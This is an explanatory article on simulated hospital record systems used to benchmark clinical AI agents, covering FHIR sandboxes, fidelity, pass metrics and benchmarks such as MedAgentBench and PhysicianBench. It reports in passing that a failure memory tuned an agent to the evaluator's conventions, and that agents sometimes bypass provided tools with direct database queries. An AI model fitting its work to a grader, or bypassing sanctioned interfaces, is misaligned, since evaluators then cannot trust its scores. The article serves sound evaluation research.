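# Simulated clinical environments for testing AI agents

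## The parts of a simulated clinical environment

A simulated clinical environment is software that imitates the computer systems of a hospital, clinic or insurer and keeps its own data, with no link to live patients. Researchers use these environments to test AI agents, language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools or operating a screen. The agent reads charts, places orders or files insurance requests inside the environment, and a grading program checks what it did.

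A typical small task is to check and correct a patient's potassium, a blood salt that the heart needs within a narrow range. In *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of 300 tasks in a simulated record system, an agent must find the patient's most recent potassium level and order a replacement dose if it is low. The instructions give the date and time, the codes for the lab test and the drug, and a dosing rule of 10 milliequivalents (mEq) by mouth for every 0.1 below the threshold, with 3.5 as the goal. A patient at 3.2 is 0.3 short and should get 30 mEq.

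### Charts, encounters and orders

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software clinicians use to read charts, place orders and write notes, together with the data it holds. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government guide, lists the usual contents as diagnoses, test results, vital signs, medications, allergies, progress notes, images, and insurance and billing details. A patient's chart is everything the record holds about that patient. The potassium result is one line in the chart, and a patient who has spent a week in hospital may have several potassium results, so the task specifies the most recent.

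Most entries in a chart belong to an encounter. HL7's *Resource Encounter*, part of the main standard for exchanging health data, defines this as an interaction between a patient and healthcare providers to deliver a service or assess the patient's health. Office visits, video calls and hospital stays are all encounters. Some hospitals open a new encounter each time a practitioner visits the bedside, while others keep one for the whole stay.

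An order is an instruction that something should happen to the patient. For drugs, HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* describes separate types of record for the order, the pharmacy's supply of the drug, and the patient taking it. An agent that places the potassium order has therefore changed the chart, but the patient has not yet taken the potassium.

### Why tests do not begin on live records

Privacy is the most immediate obstacle to using real patient data. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to patient data at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. They needed ethics committee approval, a secure private network and a contract that barred the use of their inputs for training. Even then, the model had read-only access to a data warehouse, which the hospital synchronized with its record system every 24 hours. For one task, access restrictions kept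 the tools from fetching patients' sex and age, so the researchers added these to the prompts by hand. The study covered eight patients.

An agent's errors can do more harm when it has write access. If it misreads a potassium level of 5.2 as 3.2 and orders potassium, it could raise the patient's risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, and cancelling the order does not undo a dose that a nurse has already given. Kameron Black, a co-author of *MedAgentBench*, said in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) that hospitals need to know how often agents err, and in what ways, before using them. Measuring those errors on real patients would expose them to the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

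A live record also cannot be reset. Once the agent's order is in the chart, a second attempt starts from a different chart, and the patient's potassium has changed too. In a simulator, researchers can restore the starting data. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) runs every task in its own isolated container, with a separate record server that already holds the patient's chart.

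### One task through three interfaces

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's standard for representing health data as typed, linked records called resources. A lab result is an Observation, a drug order is a MedicationRequest, and both point to a Patient. The standard also defines a REST API in which each resource type has its own web address. A program sends a GET request to that address to read or search records, and a POST request to create one.

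For an invented patient, the search for the latest potassium result looks like this:

```
GET /Observation?patient=S1000042&code=2823-3&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

The number 2823-3 is the code for serum potassium in LOINC, a shared catalogue of lab tests. The last two settings put the newest result first and limit the reply to one. The server returns a bundle with a record in it. The one below, shortened, follows HL7's published sample of a potassium result, with a lower value and an invented patient and date:

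```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "code": {"coding": [{"code": "2823-3"}]},
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S1000042"},
  "effectiveDateTime": "2023-11-13T06:20:00Z",
  "valueQuantity": {"value": 3.2, "unit": "mmol/L"}
}
```

For potassium, mmol/L and mEq/L are the same number. The agent compares 3.2 with 3.5, works out the dose and creates the order:

```
POST /MedicationRequest
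{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {"coding": [{"code": "40032-917-01"}]},
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S1000042"},
  "encounter": {"reference": "Encounter/771"},
  "dosageInstruction": [{"doseAndRate": [
    {"doseQuantity": {"value": 30, "unit": "mEq"}}]}]
}
```

A server that accepts the order stores it under a new identifier and returns the code 201, "Created". The standard requires only the status, the intent, the medication and the subject, so an order for 300 mEq, or one with no dose, is also valid FHIR. The environment therefore needs a separate check of whether the order was right.

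The same work can go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, recounts. A program known as an MCP server offers the model a list of functions, or tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, each tool comes with a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it takes. The Keio hospital's server has a tool named `lab_results`, and a call to it for the invented patient would contain:

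```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "lab_results",
    "arguments": {"patient_id": "S1000042",
      "start_date": "2023-11-06", "end_date": "2023-11-13"}
  }
}
```

The agent no longer needs the potassium code or the server address, but it now has to choose a range of dates. At Keio, when the task was to find the white-cell count closest to a given day, the model failed for one of the eight patients in five of ten runs. Masayoshi and colleagues traced errors of this kind to date ranges so wide that the reply hit its record limit, or so narrow that they missed the result. With a second tool, perhaps `order_medication` with a patient, a drug and a dose as arguments, the agent could complete the task.

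On a screen, the agent gets an image of the page or a description of its elements, and replies with clicks and keystrokes. A plausible sequence runs as follows:

1. Click the search box, type S1000042 and open the chart.
2. Open the results tab and find the newest potassium value.
3. Open the orders tab, search for oral potassium and select it.
4. Type 30 in the dose field, check the unit and click "Sign".

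This version shows no codes. The difficulty is now in finding the right row and noticing, for instance, that the list starts with the oldest results.

### What a simulator consists of

The same few parts sit behind all of these interfaces. The simulator in *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) has all of them and covers the work around prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. The clinic's staff gather evidence from the chart and submit a request, and the insurer's reviewers approve it, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

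| Part | In the potassium task | In *χ-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Patients, results and orders on a record server | A local database and an event log behind 20 applications |
| Rules for change | An order must name an existing patient | 29 case statuses, with a fixed set of legal moves between them |
| Interface | REST addresses, tools or a screen | 87 MCP tools |
| Charts | One patient's results, diagnoses and drugs | About 5,000 chart activities for 50 simulated patients |
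| Simulated people | None, or a pharmacist who questions the dose | Patients and reviewers who converse with the agent |
| Verifier | A check for one 30 mEq order in the right chart | Fixed checks and a language-model judge, both of which must pass |

The data store is the structure of tables and links, and the charts are the data the builders load into it. The simulator's state is all the data it holds at one moment, including any changes the agent has made. Write actions, such as placing an order or signing a note, change the state, while reading does not. The agent never sees the whole state at once and has to request it piece by piece, much as a clinician opens one tab after another.

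Rules for change determine what a write action does. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated radiology department, the rules require that the patient and the recipient exist and that the agent's role permits the action. They also prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice. Rules can also trigger further changes. In *χ-Bench*, a case opens on the insurer's side as soon as the clinic submits a request. Without such rules, a simulator would accept any write action, and an agent could pass by doing things no hospital system would allow.

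Simulated people are the easiest part to leave out of small tasks. But a prior authorization task needs them, because an insurer's physician may want to discuss the case with the treating physician before deciding. The fidelity each part needs, or how closely it must match the real thing, depends on what the test is meant to measure.

Every test also uses a harness, a program outside the simulator that gives the model its task, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Liu and colleagues wrote a simple one that feeds the model the whole history at each turn, cuts overlong outputs and detects loops. They used it for all 12 models to make the comparison fair. Changing the harness can change what is being tested, even when the task stays the same. For example, *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, describes a second version of *MedAgentBench* that added calculation tools and a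 memory that collects instructions after each failure, so it tests the model with those aids rather than the model alone.

For that reason, Chen and colleagues report results for pairs of harness and model. The model Kimi K2.6 solved 10.2% of their tasks in one harness and 15.1% in another. The error bars overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but each figure still measures the model and harness together.

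### Trials and pass rates

The same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, since language models do not produce identical output every time. Researchers therefore run each task several times from the same starting state, and report up to three figures:

- pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single trial, usually averaged over the trials.
- pass@3 is the share solved in at least one of three trials.
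- pass^3 is the share solved in all three.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of getting the potassium order right, independently each time. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.936, or about 94%. So the same agent could score 94, 60 or 22, depending on the metric.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which raises pass^3. The best agent in *PhysicianBench* had a pass@1 of 46% and a pass^3 of 28%. If its chance of success had been 46% on every task, pass^3 would have been about 10%. The higher figure means that the agent solved some tasks reliably and others rarely.

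On the 75 tasks of *χ-Bench*, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 20.9% on pass@1, 30.7% on pass@3 and 9.3% on pass^3. This means it solved 7 tasks in all three attempts, 10 in two, 6 in one and 52 in none. The 16 tasks it solved only some of the time are a problem for a hospital, because a single successful demonstration would make the agent look safe to use on them.

Jiang and colleagues reported only pass@1 because one wrong action can do serious harm in a clinic. That is a good reason not to use pass@3, which counts a task as passed even if two of three attempts fail, but it is an equally good reason to use pass^3, which they did not measure. They left the consistency of repeated actions to later research.

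### From exam questions to record systems

For years the standard tests of medical AI were exam questions. MedQA, for example, draws multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, and a model needs no tools to answer them. *MedAgentBench*, which appeared in January 2025, described such tests as saturated. A model could know the right dose of potassium and still be unable to find the patient's lab result or place a valid order.

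*MedAgentBench* tested those abilities with short tasks, each limited to eight rounds of interaction. Tasks grew much longer in 2026. *PhysicianBench*, from May, averages 27 tool calls per task and has the agent retrieve data, reason about it, place orders and write documentation. *χ-Bench*, also from May, moves a case between roles such as nurse reviewer and medical director, and the agent cannot edit a step after submitting it.

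Dissatisfaction with the older tests had been growing. In January, Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) warned that many claims of "physician-level" performance rest on narrow benchmarks that leave out the uncertainty and complicated workflows of everyday care. In July, *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2026) called for benchmarks that assess reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. By that standard, an agent that orders 30 mEq of potassium without opening the patient's results should fail, even if the dose is correct.

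## What fidelity means and how much of it a test needs

Every simulator differs from the hospital it imitates. It is faithful for a given claim if those differences would not change whether the claim is true. Suppose an agent places 80% of its potassium orders correctly in a simulator but would place 74% correctly in the hospital. The simulator is faithful for the claim that the agent gets most orders right, but not for the claim that it gets at least three quarters right.

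In educational testing, the theorist Samuel Messick held that researchers should validate the inferences they draw from a test score rather than the test itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows him in its framework for assessing measures of machine-written text. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* takes a similar view of simulators, calling them "high-fidelity" only in relation to a research question or training goal. A simulator for practising a golf swing has to elicit realistic movements, while one for a purely mental task may not need to.

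The same test material can therefore support one claim and not another. Diagnosis benchmarks usually describe each case in text drawn from notes that doctors wrote after making the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*, gave six agents the same 1,053 emergency cases in different versions, including one based on information available on arrival and one written as a benchmark-style summary of the later record. Every agent scored higher with the summary, by 7.2 percentage points on average. This difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival version also lacked the history a doctor would take at the bedside.

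The six agents ranked almost the same in both versions. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.87, which without ties means that one of the 15 pairs swapped places. The summaries are therefore fairly good evidence that one agent is better than another, but they are a poor basis for estimating the share of patients an agent would diagnose correctly.

### Five kinds of fidelity

Builders can copy a hospital in five respects, and a simulator may be close in one and far off in another.

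Record fidelity is how closely the simulated charts match real ones, including their gaps and contradictions. If every simulated patient has only one potassium result, the test cannot show whether an agent would pick the most recent of several.

Fidelity of behaviour concerns what happens after an action. A signed order should appear in the chart, and once the patient has taken the dose, the next potassium result should reflect it. These responses should also take a realistic amount of time. *From Realism to Learner Engagement* (Pico, Evain and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint on training clinicians, gives the example of a test result that arrives in 2 minutes when it should take 20. Trainees then learn decisions that suit the exercise but may be wrong on a ward.

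Which interface a simulation should copy depends on how the agent will work. *MedUIGym* (2026) simulates a record system for agents that use a mouse and keyboard, because much of the work in an EHR takes place on screen. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) instead gives its agents record-retrieval tools, because deployed clinical AI commonly reaches records through FHIR or a vendor's own programming interface. It also offers direct database queries as a fallback and logs them separately, so researchers can see when an agent bypasses the tools.

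Institutional rules determine who may do what and in what order. The simulator in *χ-Bench* has rules to keep reviewers independent across the nurse's review, the medical director's review and the peer-to-peer discussion with the treating doctor, and it tracks who wrote and who signed each document. Other people are the last of the five. Patients withhold or forget things, and an insurer's reviewer may ask for evidence that the clinic did not send.

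Older research on training devices divides fidelity differently. According to *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education*, research that began in the 1970s came to distinguish physical, functional, behavioural and perceptual fidelity. Perceptual fidelity is about the trainee's experience, and the nearest equivalent for an AI agent is whether it treats the simulated hospital as real.

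### Appearance, difficulty and repeatability

A record server with web addresses but no screens looks nothing like an EHR, but the missing screens don't affect the result if the hospital plans to connect its agent through FHIR. It can matter a great deal whether the server carries out write actions, so that it stores each order and returns it in later searches. Liu and colleagues designed *PhysicianBench* to execute these actions, and criticise *MedAgentBench* for assessing only the intent of an action. The two methods may give the same result for a single potassium order, but their results differ when a later step has to read what an earlier step wrote.

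A simulated order screen can look exactly like a hospital's but accept every order. If an agent types 300 mEq instead of 30, the hospital's system would block the order and the agent might correct it, but the simulated screen lets it through. A verifier that checks the dose would then fail the agent on a task it could have completed in the hospital, while one that checks only that an order exists would pass it despite the dangerous dose. The simulated screen is still faithful enough to test whether the agent can find the patient, the dose field and the "Sign" button.

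*MedCUA-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much such details matter. It tested agents that see only screenshots in 18 clinical scenarios. Fifteen are reconstructions of clinical software, and the other three use real software: one runs OpenEMR, an open-source record system, and two use OHIF, a viewer for medical images. The best model, GPT-5.4, completed 54.2% of all tasks, but no model completed more than 8.3% of those on OpenEMR. Yu and colleagues point to nested menus, dialogs that steal focus, small click targets and strict server checks. The evidence is thin, though. If the 432 tasks divide evenly among the scenarios, OpenEMR has only 24, and the best models completed two of them. The OpenEMR tasks also differ from those on the reconstructed screens, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

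Real software, such as OHIF, is not always harder for agents. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, completed 45.8% of the tasks in OHIF and 6.2% overall.

A benchmark can also be harder than the job it imitates. Chen and colleagues ran a "marathon" version of *χ-Bench* in which an agent had to finish all 25 tasks of one domain in a single session. Working on one task at a time, GPT-5.5 had solved 20.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 24.4%. In the marathon they averaged 3.8%. In the marathon runs that Chen and colleagues inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once. This result matters to a clinic that wants to leave one agent running through a queue, but matters little to one that can start a fresh session for each case.

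Even the ordinary version stops each trial after 30 minutes, a limit the job itself doesn't have, and this cap accounts for roughly 7% of the failed trials. People needed 21 steps on average to complete the tasks. Chen and colleagues have not yet measured how often skilled staff would pass them all, so a low score cannot show how far the agents fall short of the people who do this work.

Resetting the data before every trial makes a test more repeatable, but it does not make the simulator more like a hospital, where no two patients or reviewers respond in quite the same way.

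### Is a closer copy always a better test?

The case for copying as much as possible runs as follows:

1. A test is good to the extent that its score matches what the agent would achieve in the hospital.
2. What the agent achieves depends on the records, responses, interface, rules and people it meets.
3. Any difference in these can therefore change the score.
4. Builders cannot tell in advance which differences will change it.
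5. So every difference they remove makes the test better.

The first premise is too narrow, because researchers also use tests to compare agents, and a test that scores every agent too high can still rank them correctly. The second is hard to dispute. The third is true but incomplete, because some differences have almost no effect. Many diagnosis benchmarks use a program to invent results for tests that the real patient never had, and their builders worry that these results will reveal the diagnosis if the program has access to it. When Zhu and colleagues gave the diagnosis to five such programs, the invented lab results became at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing.

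That finding also supports the fourth premise. Builders had guarded the test results and filtered diagnosis names out of the case descriptions, but most of the extra help came from the rest of the text.

Correcting one difference between a simulation and the hospital does not necessarily make the test more accurate, because errors can offset each other. A summary written with hindsight may make a case too easy while a time limit makes it too hard. If the builders correct only the summary, an agent's score could end up further from the one it would get in the hospital. They should therefore measure the effect of a difference by running the same agents with and without it.

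Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of inventing lab results, using 175 cases of the kind that blood and urine tests usually settle. The program inventing the results had either the full case file or only the patient's sex and main complaint. An agent that used the results was right 4 percentage points more often when the program had the full file. A weaker agent that ignored the results showed no such difference. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the fidelity a test needs depends partly on the agent being tested.

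Some claims require a much closer copy of a real hospital. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* proposes a digital hospital in which one engine tracks beds, staff workloads and equipment while another simulates how each patient's disease responds to treatment. Such a system could test whether an agent that does its best for one patient causes delays for others, though the number of beds would not affect the result of a test of potassium dosing.

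Cost is the most practical objection to copying everything. The *χ-Bench* simulator took about 115,000 lines of Python, and Chen and colleagues put the project's total cost at roughly $30,000. The true cost was probably higher, because the authors who reviewed cases were paid only their usual salaries. Money spent on simulating more applications also can't be spent on adding tasks. With 75 tasks, the best agent's score of 28.0% has a 95% interval from 19.6% to 36.9%, and a more detailed simulator would not narrow that interval.

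Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather accept that good simulated environments will be technically and financially demanding. They want the design to reflect the agent's intended role, with stricter evaluation for systems that do clinical work on their own than for those that support a clinician. This is a sensible way to decide how much fidelity to build. Testing an agent that drafts orders for a doctor to check requires a realistic chart. If the agent signs the orders itself, the test also needs realistic safeguards and consequences.

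Realistic simulated people make trials harder to repeat. A simulated reviewer who improvises gives every agent a different conversation, while a scripted one always asks the same questions. Running more trials can average out this variation, but it cannot correct for a simulated person who is consistently too helpful. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit called PULSE-CARE, in which agents' scores changed substantially when researchers swapped one patient simulator for another.

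### The debate in medical education

Medical educators have long argued about whether realistic detail is worth paying for. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared high- and low-fidelity simulators for listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex skills such as resuscitation. Training on either type led to better performance than no training. High-fidelity simulators can cost close to six figures, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for them, and the average difference in performance was 1% to 2%.

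Some of the cheap substitutes look nothing like a patient. ICE Blog's *Simulation Education* describes an experiment in which a foam cup and two drinking straws worked as well as a high-fidelity trainer for teaching doctors to remove stones from the ureter. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* mentions chicken breasts, which teachers use for practising ultrasound-guided access to blood vessels. That skill only requires a substitute that behaves enough like human tissue under ultrasound, and chicken breast does.

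Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, concluded that their field should abandon the word "fidelity". They proposed replacing it with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", which is how well the simulator's workings correspond to the real task. They wanted educators to prioritize functional task alignment. Similarly, according to *Simulation-based education* (2022), trying to make everything as realistic as possible is often futile.

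Pico and colleagues instead keep the term "high fidelity" but redefine it as a deliberate match between the simulation and its teaching goal. They acknowledge that some educators think realistic simulations are more immersive and prepare learners better for complex settings, and that this may be true for team crises or emotional preparation. But they attribute the benefit in those cases to the match with the skill being taught, not to realism itself. They also warn that too much detail can overload a learner. A chart full of irrelevant notes could similarly overload an agent, but the clutter may be worth copying because real charts have it too.

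The distinction between resemblance and function carries over to AI testing better than the 1% to 2% figure does. Norman and colleagues compared how much people learned, whereas a benchmark has to measure what an agent can already do. People can learn well by practicing on a foam cup even if their performance on it is a poor basis for predicting how an operation will go. Tests of hospital software are a closer precedent. Jensen (2013) cites work by Dahl and colleagues that compared the dimensions of fidelity in training with those in usability tests of mobile technology for hospitals.

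### A comparison on nine properties

Builders often present fidelity as a checklist. Chen and colleagues compared *χ-Bench* with 29 other benchmarks, 19 in healthcare and 10 for general agents, on nine properties. Each benchmark gets a full mark, a partial mark or none on each property.

| Property | What earns a full mark | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Clinical, insurance or population-health work | Subject |
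| API tools | Actions through program calls rather than text or screens | Interface |
| Long horizon | Many turns or separate stages | Length and difficulty |
| Policy density | A handbook of several documents, above about 10,000 tokens (word pieces) | Institutional rules |
| Multi-role composition | Two or more roles with their own tools, and handoffs that the agent cannot undo | Institutional rules |
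| Multilateral interaction | Live conversations that the task requires | Other people |
| Hidden state | Information that the agent must draw out by interacting | Other people |
| In situ | A verifier that inspects the simulator's stored data | Grading |
| LLM judge | A language model that does at least part of the scoring | Grading |

*χ-Bench* is the only benchmark in the table with full marks on all nine properties, and no other has more than five. Chen and colleagues chose the properties themselves and write that their benchmark meets them all "by construction". The table is a useful guide to what *χ-Bench* adds, especially its long policies and required conversations, but a poor measure of fidelity. None of the properties covers how closely the charts resemble real ones, and one of them, the use of a language-model judge, has nothing to do with the hospital.

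The mark for API tools puts benchmarks that copy what staff see at a disadvantage. HealthAdminBench doesn't get that mark because it tests agents on the screens of a record system, two insurer portals and a fax system. Yu and colleagues' own table compares HealthAdminBench with 11 other benchmarks on seven properties. It gives HealthAdminBench a full mark for working through the screen and MedAgentBench none. Yu and colleagues count purely rule-based grading as a strength, so HealthAdminBench gets only a partial mark for grading because it uses a language-model judge. Chen and colleagues gave it a full mark for using one.

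Only *MedCUA-Bench* meets all seven properties in the comparison. It receives a full mark for one of them, real clinical software, although 15 of its 18 scenarios are reconstructed. HealthAdminBench receives no mark for that property because its applications are simulated.

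## Record servers that agents can read and write

The simplest environment for a clinical agent is a FHIR server holding the charts that the tasks require, with no graphical interface. Developers call this a sandbox because the agent's orders never reach a pharmacy or a ward.

### Building a FHIR sandbox

Most of the software already exists. HAPI FHIR is an open-source server that implements the standard, and developers use it for ordinary health software as well as for benchmarks. *Standardizing Disaster Health Data Visualization Using Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources in Indonesia* describes a dashboard that runs on it, and Liu and colleagues used it for *PhysicianBench*. A sandbox for the potassium task would take five steps:

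1. Install the server. It starts out empty, but already has an address for every resource type. Besides GET and POST, *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* lists three other requests in the FHIR standard: PUT updates a record, PATCH changes part of one, and DELETE removes it.
2. Attach a database, where the server keeps its resources. The Indonesian project used PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate program. Liu and colleagues used H2, which can keep everything in a file beside the server, so that copying the file copies all the data.
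3. Load the charts. The patient goes in first, followed by the encounters, results and orders that point to the patient. Each potassium result needs the code 2823-3, or a search for that code will miss it.
4. Save the server and its filled database as a container image, a package from which a program such as Docker can start any number of identical copies, called containers.
5. Start a new container for each trial, let the agent work, run the verifier, and delete the container.

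With Docker, the last step might look like this:

```
docker run -d --name trial-1 -p 8080:8080 potassium-task
# the agent works, then the verifier checks http://localhost:8080/fhir
docker rm -f trial-1
```

The verifier has to run before the final command, because the agent's orders exist only inside the container.

The instructions also have to set the date. A chart stops on a particular day, so an agent that used today's date would find no results from the last 24 hours. One task in *PhysicianBench* is set at 7:00 on 20 June 2022.

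Liu and colleagues destroy each container after grading so that no orders carry over to the next trial. If a builder instead kept one server running and deleted the agent's orders after each trial, any order left behind would affect the next one. A careful agent would find the earlier 30 mEq order and rightly not place another, and the verifier would then fail it for creating nothing.

### The formal model

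Liu and colleagues describe each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is the standard mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the whole situation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on anything earlier. Their version has seven parts, written (S, A, T, O, Ω, I, C):

| Symbol | Meaning | In the potassium task |
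|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | The chart, plus any orders and files the agent has added |
| A | The possible actions | Searching for results, creating an order |
| T | The rule for the next state | A search changes nothing, while an order adds a record |
| O | The possible observations | A result of 3.2, or confirmation of an order |
| Ω | The rule for what the agent observes | Only the records that match its search |
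| I | The instruction | Check the potassium and replace it if low |
| C | The checkpoints for grading | One order for 30 mEq in the right chart |

At turn t, the agent chooses an action a_t on the basis of the instruction and its earlier observations, o_1 to o_(t−1). It receives a new observation o_t, and the state becomes s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t). If s_1 is the starting chart, a good trial might run as follows:

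```
a_1 = find latest potassium     o_1 = 3.2             s_2 = s_1
a_2 = order 30 mEq              o_2 = order stored    s_3 = s_2 + order
a_3 = list potassium orders     o_3 = one order       s_4 = s_3
```

The checkpoints here replace the per-step reward of a standard POMDP, and an agent passes the task only if it passes every checkpoint.

In this model T is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. When an agent passes one trial of a task and fails another trial of the same task, the difference comes from the agent, not the simulated chart. The state also changes only when the agent acts, so no nurse gives the potassium and no new result arrives overnight. An agent can order a blood test for 8 the next morning, but it will never have to interpret the result.

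In a trial that Liu and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.6 at first observed only part of a patient's record. It searched for the patient's diagnoses with a limit of 20 and got 20, then later searched again with a higher limit and got 47. An agent that stopped after the first search would have missed 27 entries. The harness also cuts off any reply at 10,000 characters and adds a hint about narrowing the search.

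### MedAgentBench and its later scores

*MedAgentBench* was the first benchmark to test agents on clinical tasks in a record system that follows FHIR. Jiang and colleagues loaded a server with 785,207 records from the de-identified charts of 100 patients. They used ten templates to create 300 tasks. Some only required looking up a value, while others, such as the potassium task, also required placing an order. The agent received descriptions of nine functions and had to write each web request itself.

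Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best of the 12 models tested in early 2025, completing 209 of 300 tasks (69.67%). Chen, Postelnik and colleagues soon reached 91.0% in *MedAgentBench v2* with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They replaced the handwritten web requests with ready-made tools, added a calculator and a tool for submitting the final answer, and told the agent to plan before acting. These changes may not account for the whole gain, because GPT-4.1 was also a newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

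Adding a memory of past failures raised the score to 98.0%. Each memory entry was one to three sentences of advice. The system wrote it using the task, the agent's answer and the evaluator's output, and was prompted to consider what the evaluation function tests. The score therefore partly reflects how well the agent had learned the benchmark's conventions.

One of these conventions concerned HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over several months. The task was to find the latest result and order a new test if it was more than a year old. The instructions did not cover patients with no result, and the agent ordered the test for them only some of the time. The memory included an instruction to order the test in such cases, which matched the evaluator's expected answer. This is a sensible reading of the task, but in a hospital, staff would have to supply such corrections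 before an agent could learn from them.

A set of 300 new tasks gives better evidence of how the agent handles unfamiliar work. A physician chose the most relevant tasks from those generated by OpenAI's o3 model, and the co-author who ran the agent had not seen them beforehand. The agent completed 266 (88.67%), which is below the accuracy of more than 95% that Chen, Postelnik and colleagues consider necessary for patient safety.

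The potassium task asked for a replacement dose if the level was low, and then for a follow-up blood test to be paired with "this order". Because of this wording, the agent sometimes ordered the test for patients whose potassium was normal. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues concede that a person might make the same mistake.

Other failures may have come from the setup. Searches during a trial returned at most 200 records, while the evaluator's could return up to 5,000, so an agent could correctly average every value it received and still get the wrong answer.

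### What happens when orders are only text

The server in the original *MedAgentBench* took about 90 seconds to start. Starting a fresh one for each of the 300 tasks would have added seven and a half hours per model if the tasks ran one after another. The tasks were short, with GPT-4.1's average response times ranging from about 8 to 21 seconds in tests.

Jiang and colleagues therefore let only read requests reach the server. When an agent issued an order, the harness reported success without sending the order to the server, and the verifier later checked the text of the request. In the notation of the formal model, T(s, a) = s for every action, including write actions.

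Agents never change the server, so it doesn't need resetting. The text of a single potassium order is still enough to check the patient, drug and dose. Problems arise when an agent does more than the minimum, or makes a mistake that a working server would reveal.

| What the agent does | If the order is only text | If the server stores the order |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for its order afterwards | The search finds nothing | The search returns the order |
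| Sends the same order twice | Both replies report success, and the chart shows neither order | The chart shows two orders, 60 mEq in all |
| Mistypes the patient's number | The reply reports success | A server that checks references rejects the order, and the agent can correct it |
| Needs the order's identifier later | There is no stored order to refer to | The server has assigned an identifier |

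The effects in the first two rows can combine. An agent may place a correct order, look for it, find nothing and reasonably try again. A verifier that counts requests would fail this agent for a duplicate it would not have created in a hospital, while one that looks only for a correct order would pass it but also pass an agent that carelessly ordered the potassium twice. The shortcut can therefore make scores too low or too high. The overall effect may be small because most of the tasks are short, but measuring it would require running the same agents on the same tasks with working orders.

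Cancelling an order is harder to represent as text. One of the new tasks in *MedAgentBench v2* asked the agent to find duplicate orders for heparin, a blood thinner, and discontinue the older one. According to Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, the agent did not recognize that it only had to issue another MedicationRequest for the same drug, with a status of "canceled" or "completed". But in FHIR, a POST request creates a new record, so on a server that stored it, the chart would contain a new, cancelled order and the old one would still be active. Stopping the old order takes a PUT or PATCH request, and the agent had no tool for either. A check of the request's text could therefore pass the agent even though the patient would still be due two doses of heparin.

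### PhysicianBench

In *PhysicianBench*, by contrast, the server stores every order. The 100 tasks span 21 specialties and come from electronic consultations. In these, a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reviews the chart and replies in writing. From 185 candidate cases, Liu and colleagues kept those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and more than one source of data. They de-identified the patients' records and altered them further.

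The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, and four create drug orders, requests for tests or referrals, appointments, and messages. The last writes files, such as a treatment plan. An agent can make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, compared with eight in *MedAgentBench*. Later actions can build on earlier ones. For example, when the agent books an appointment, it can name the referral it is based on. If a request fails, the harness returns the error to the agent, which can try again.

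The table shows six of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested in May 2026.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Average tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% | 35.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 5.0% | 42.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 16.7 |

In June, Liu and colleagues' leaderboard still listed the same models and scores. The 46.3% result therefore applies to the models of spring 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since.

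GPT-5.5 could have passed most checkpoints and still scored 46.3%, because missing one checkpoint fails the whole task. The benchmark has 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 per task. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 0.89^6.7 = 0.46 of the tasks. In practice failures are not independent, because an early mistake often spoils later steps, but the calculation shows how strict the rule is. This strictness explains some of the gap between these scores and the 91.0% on *MedAgentBench*, where the tasks had fewer parts that could go wrong.

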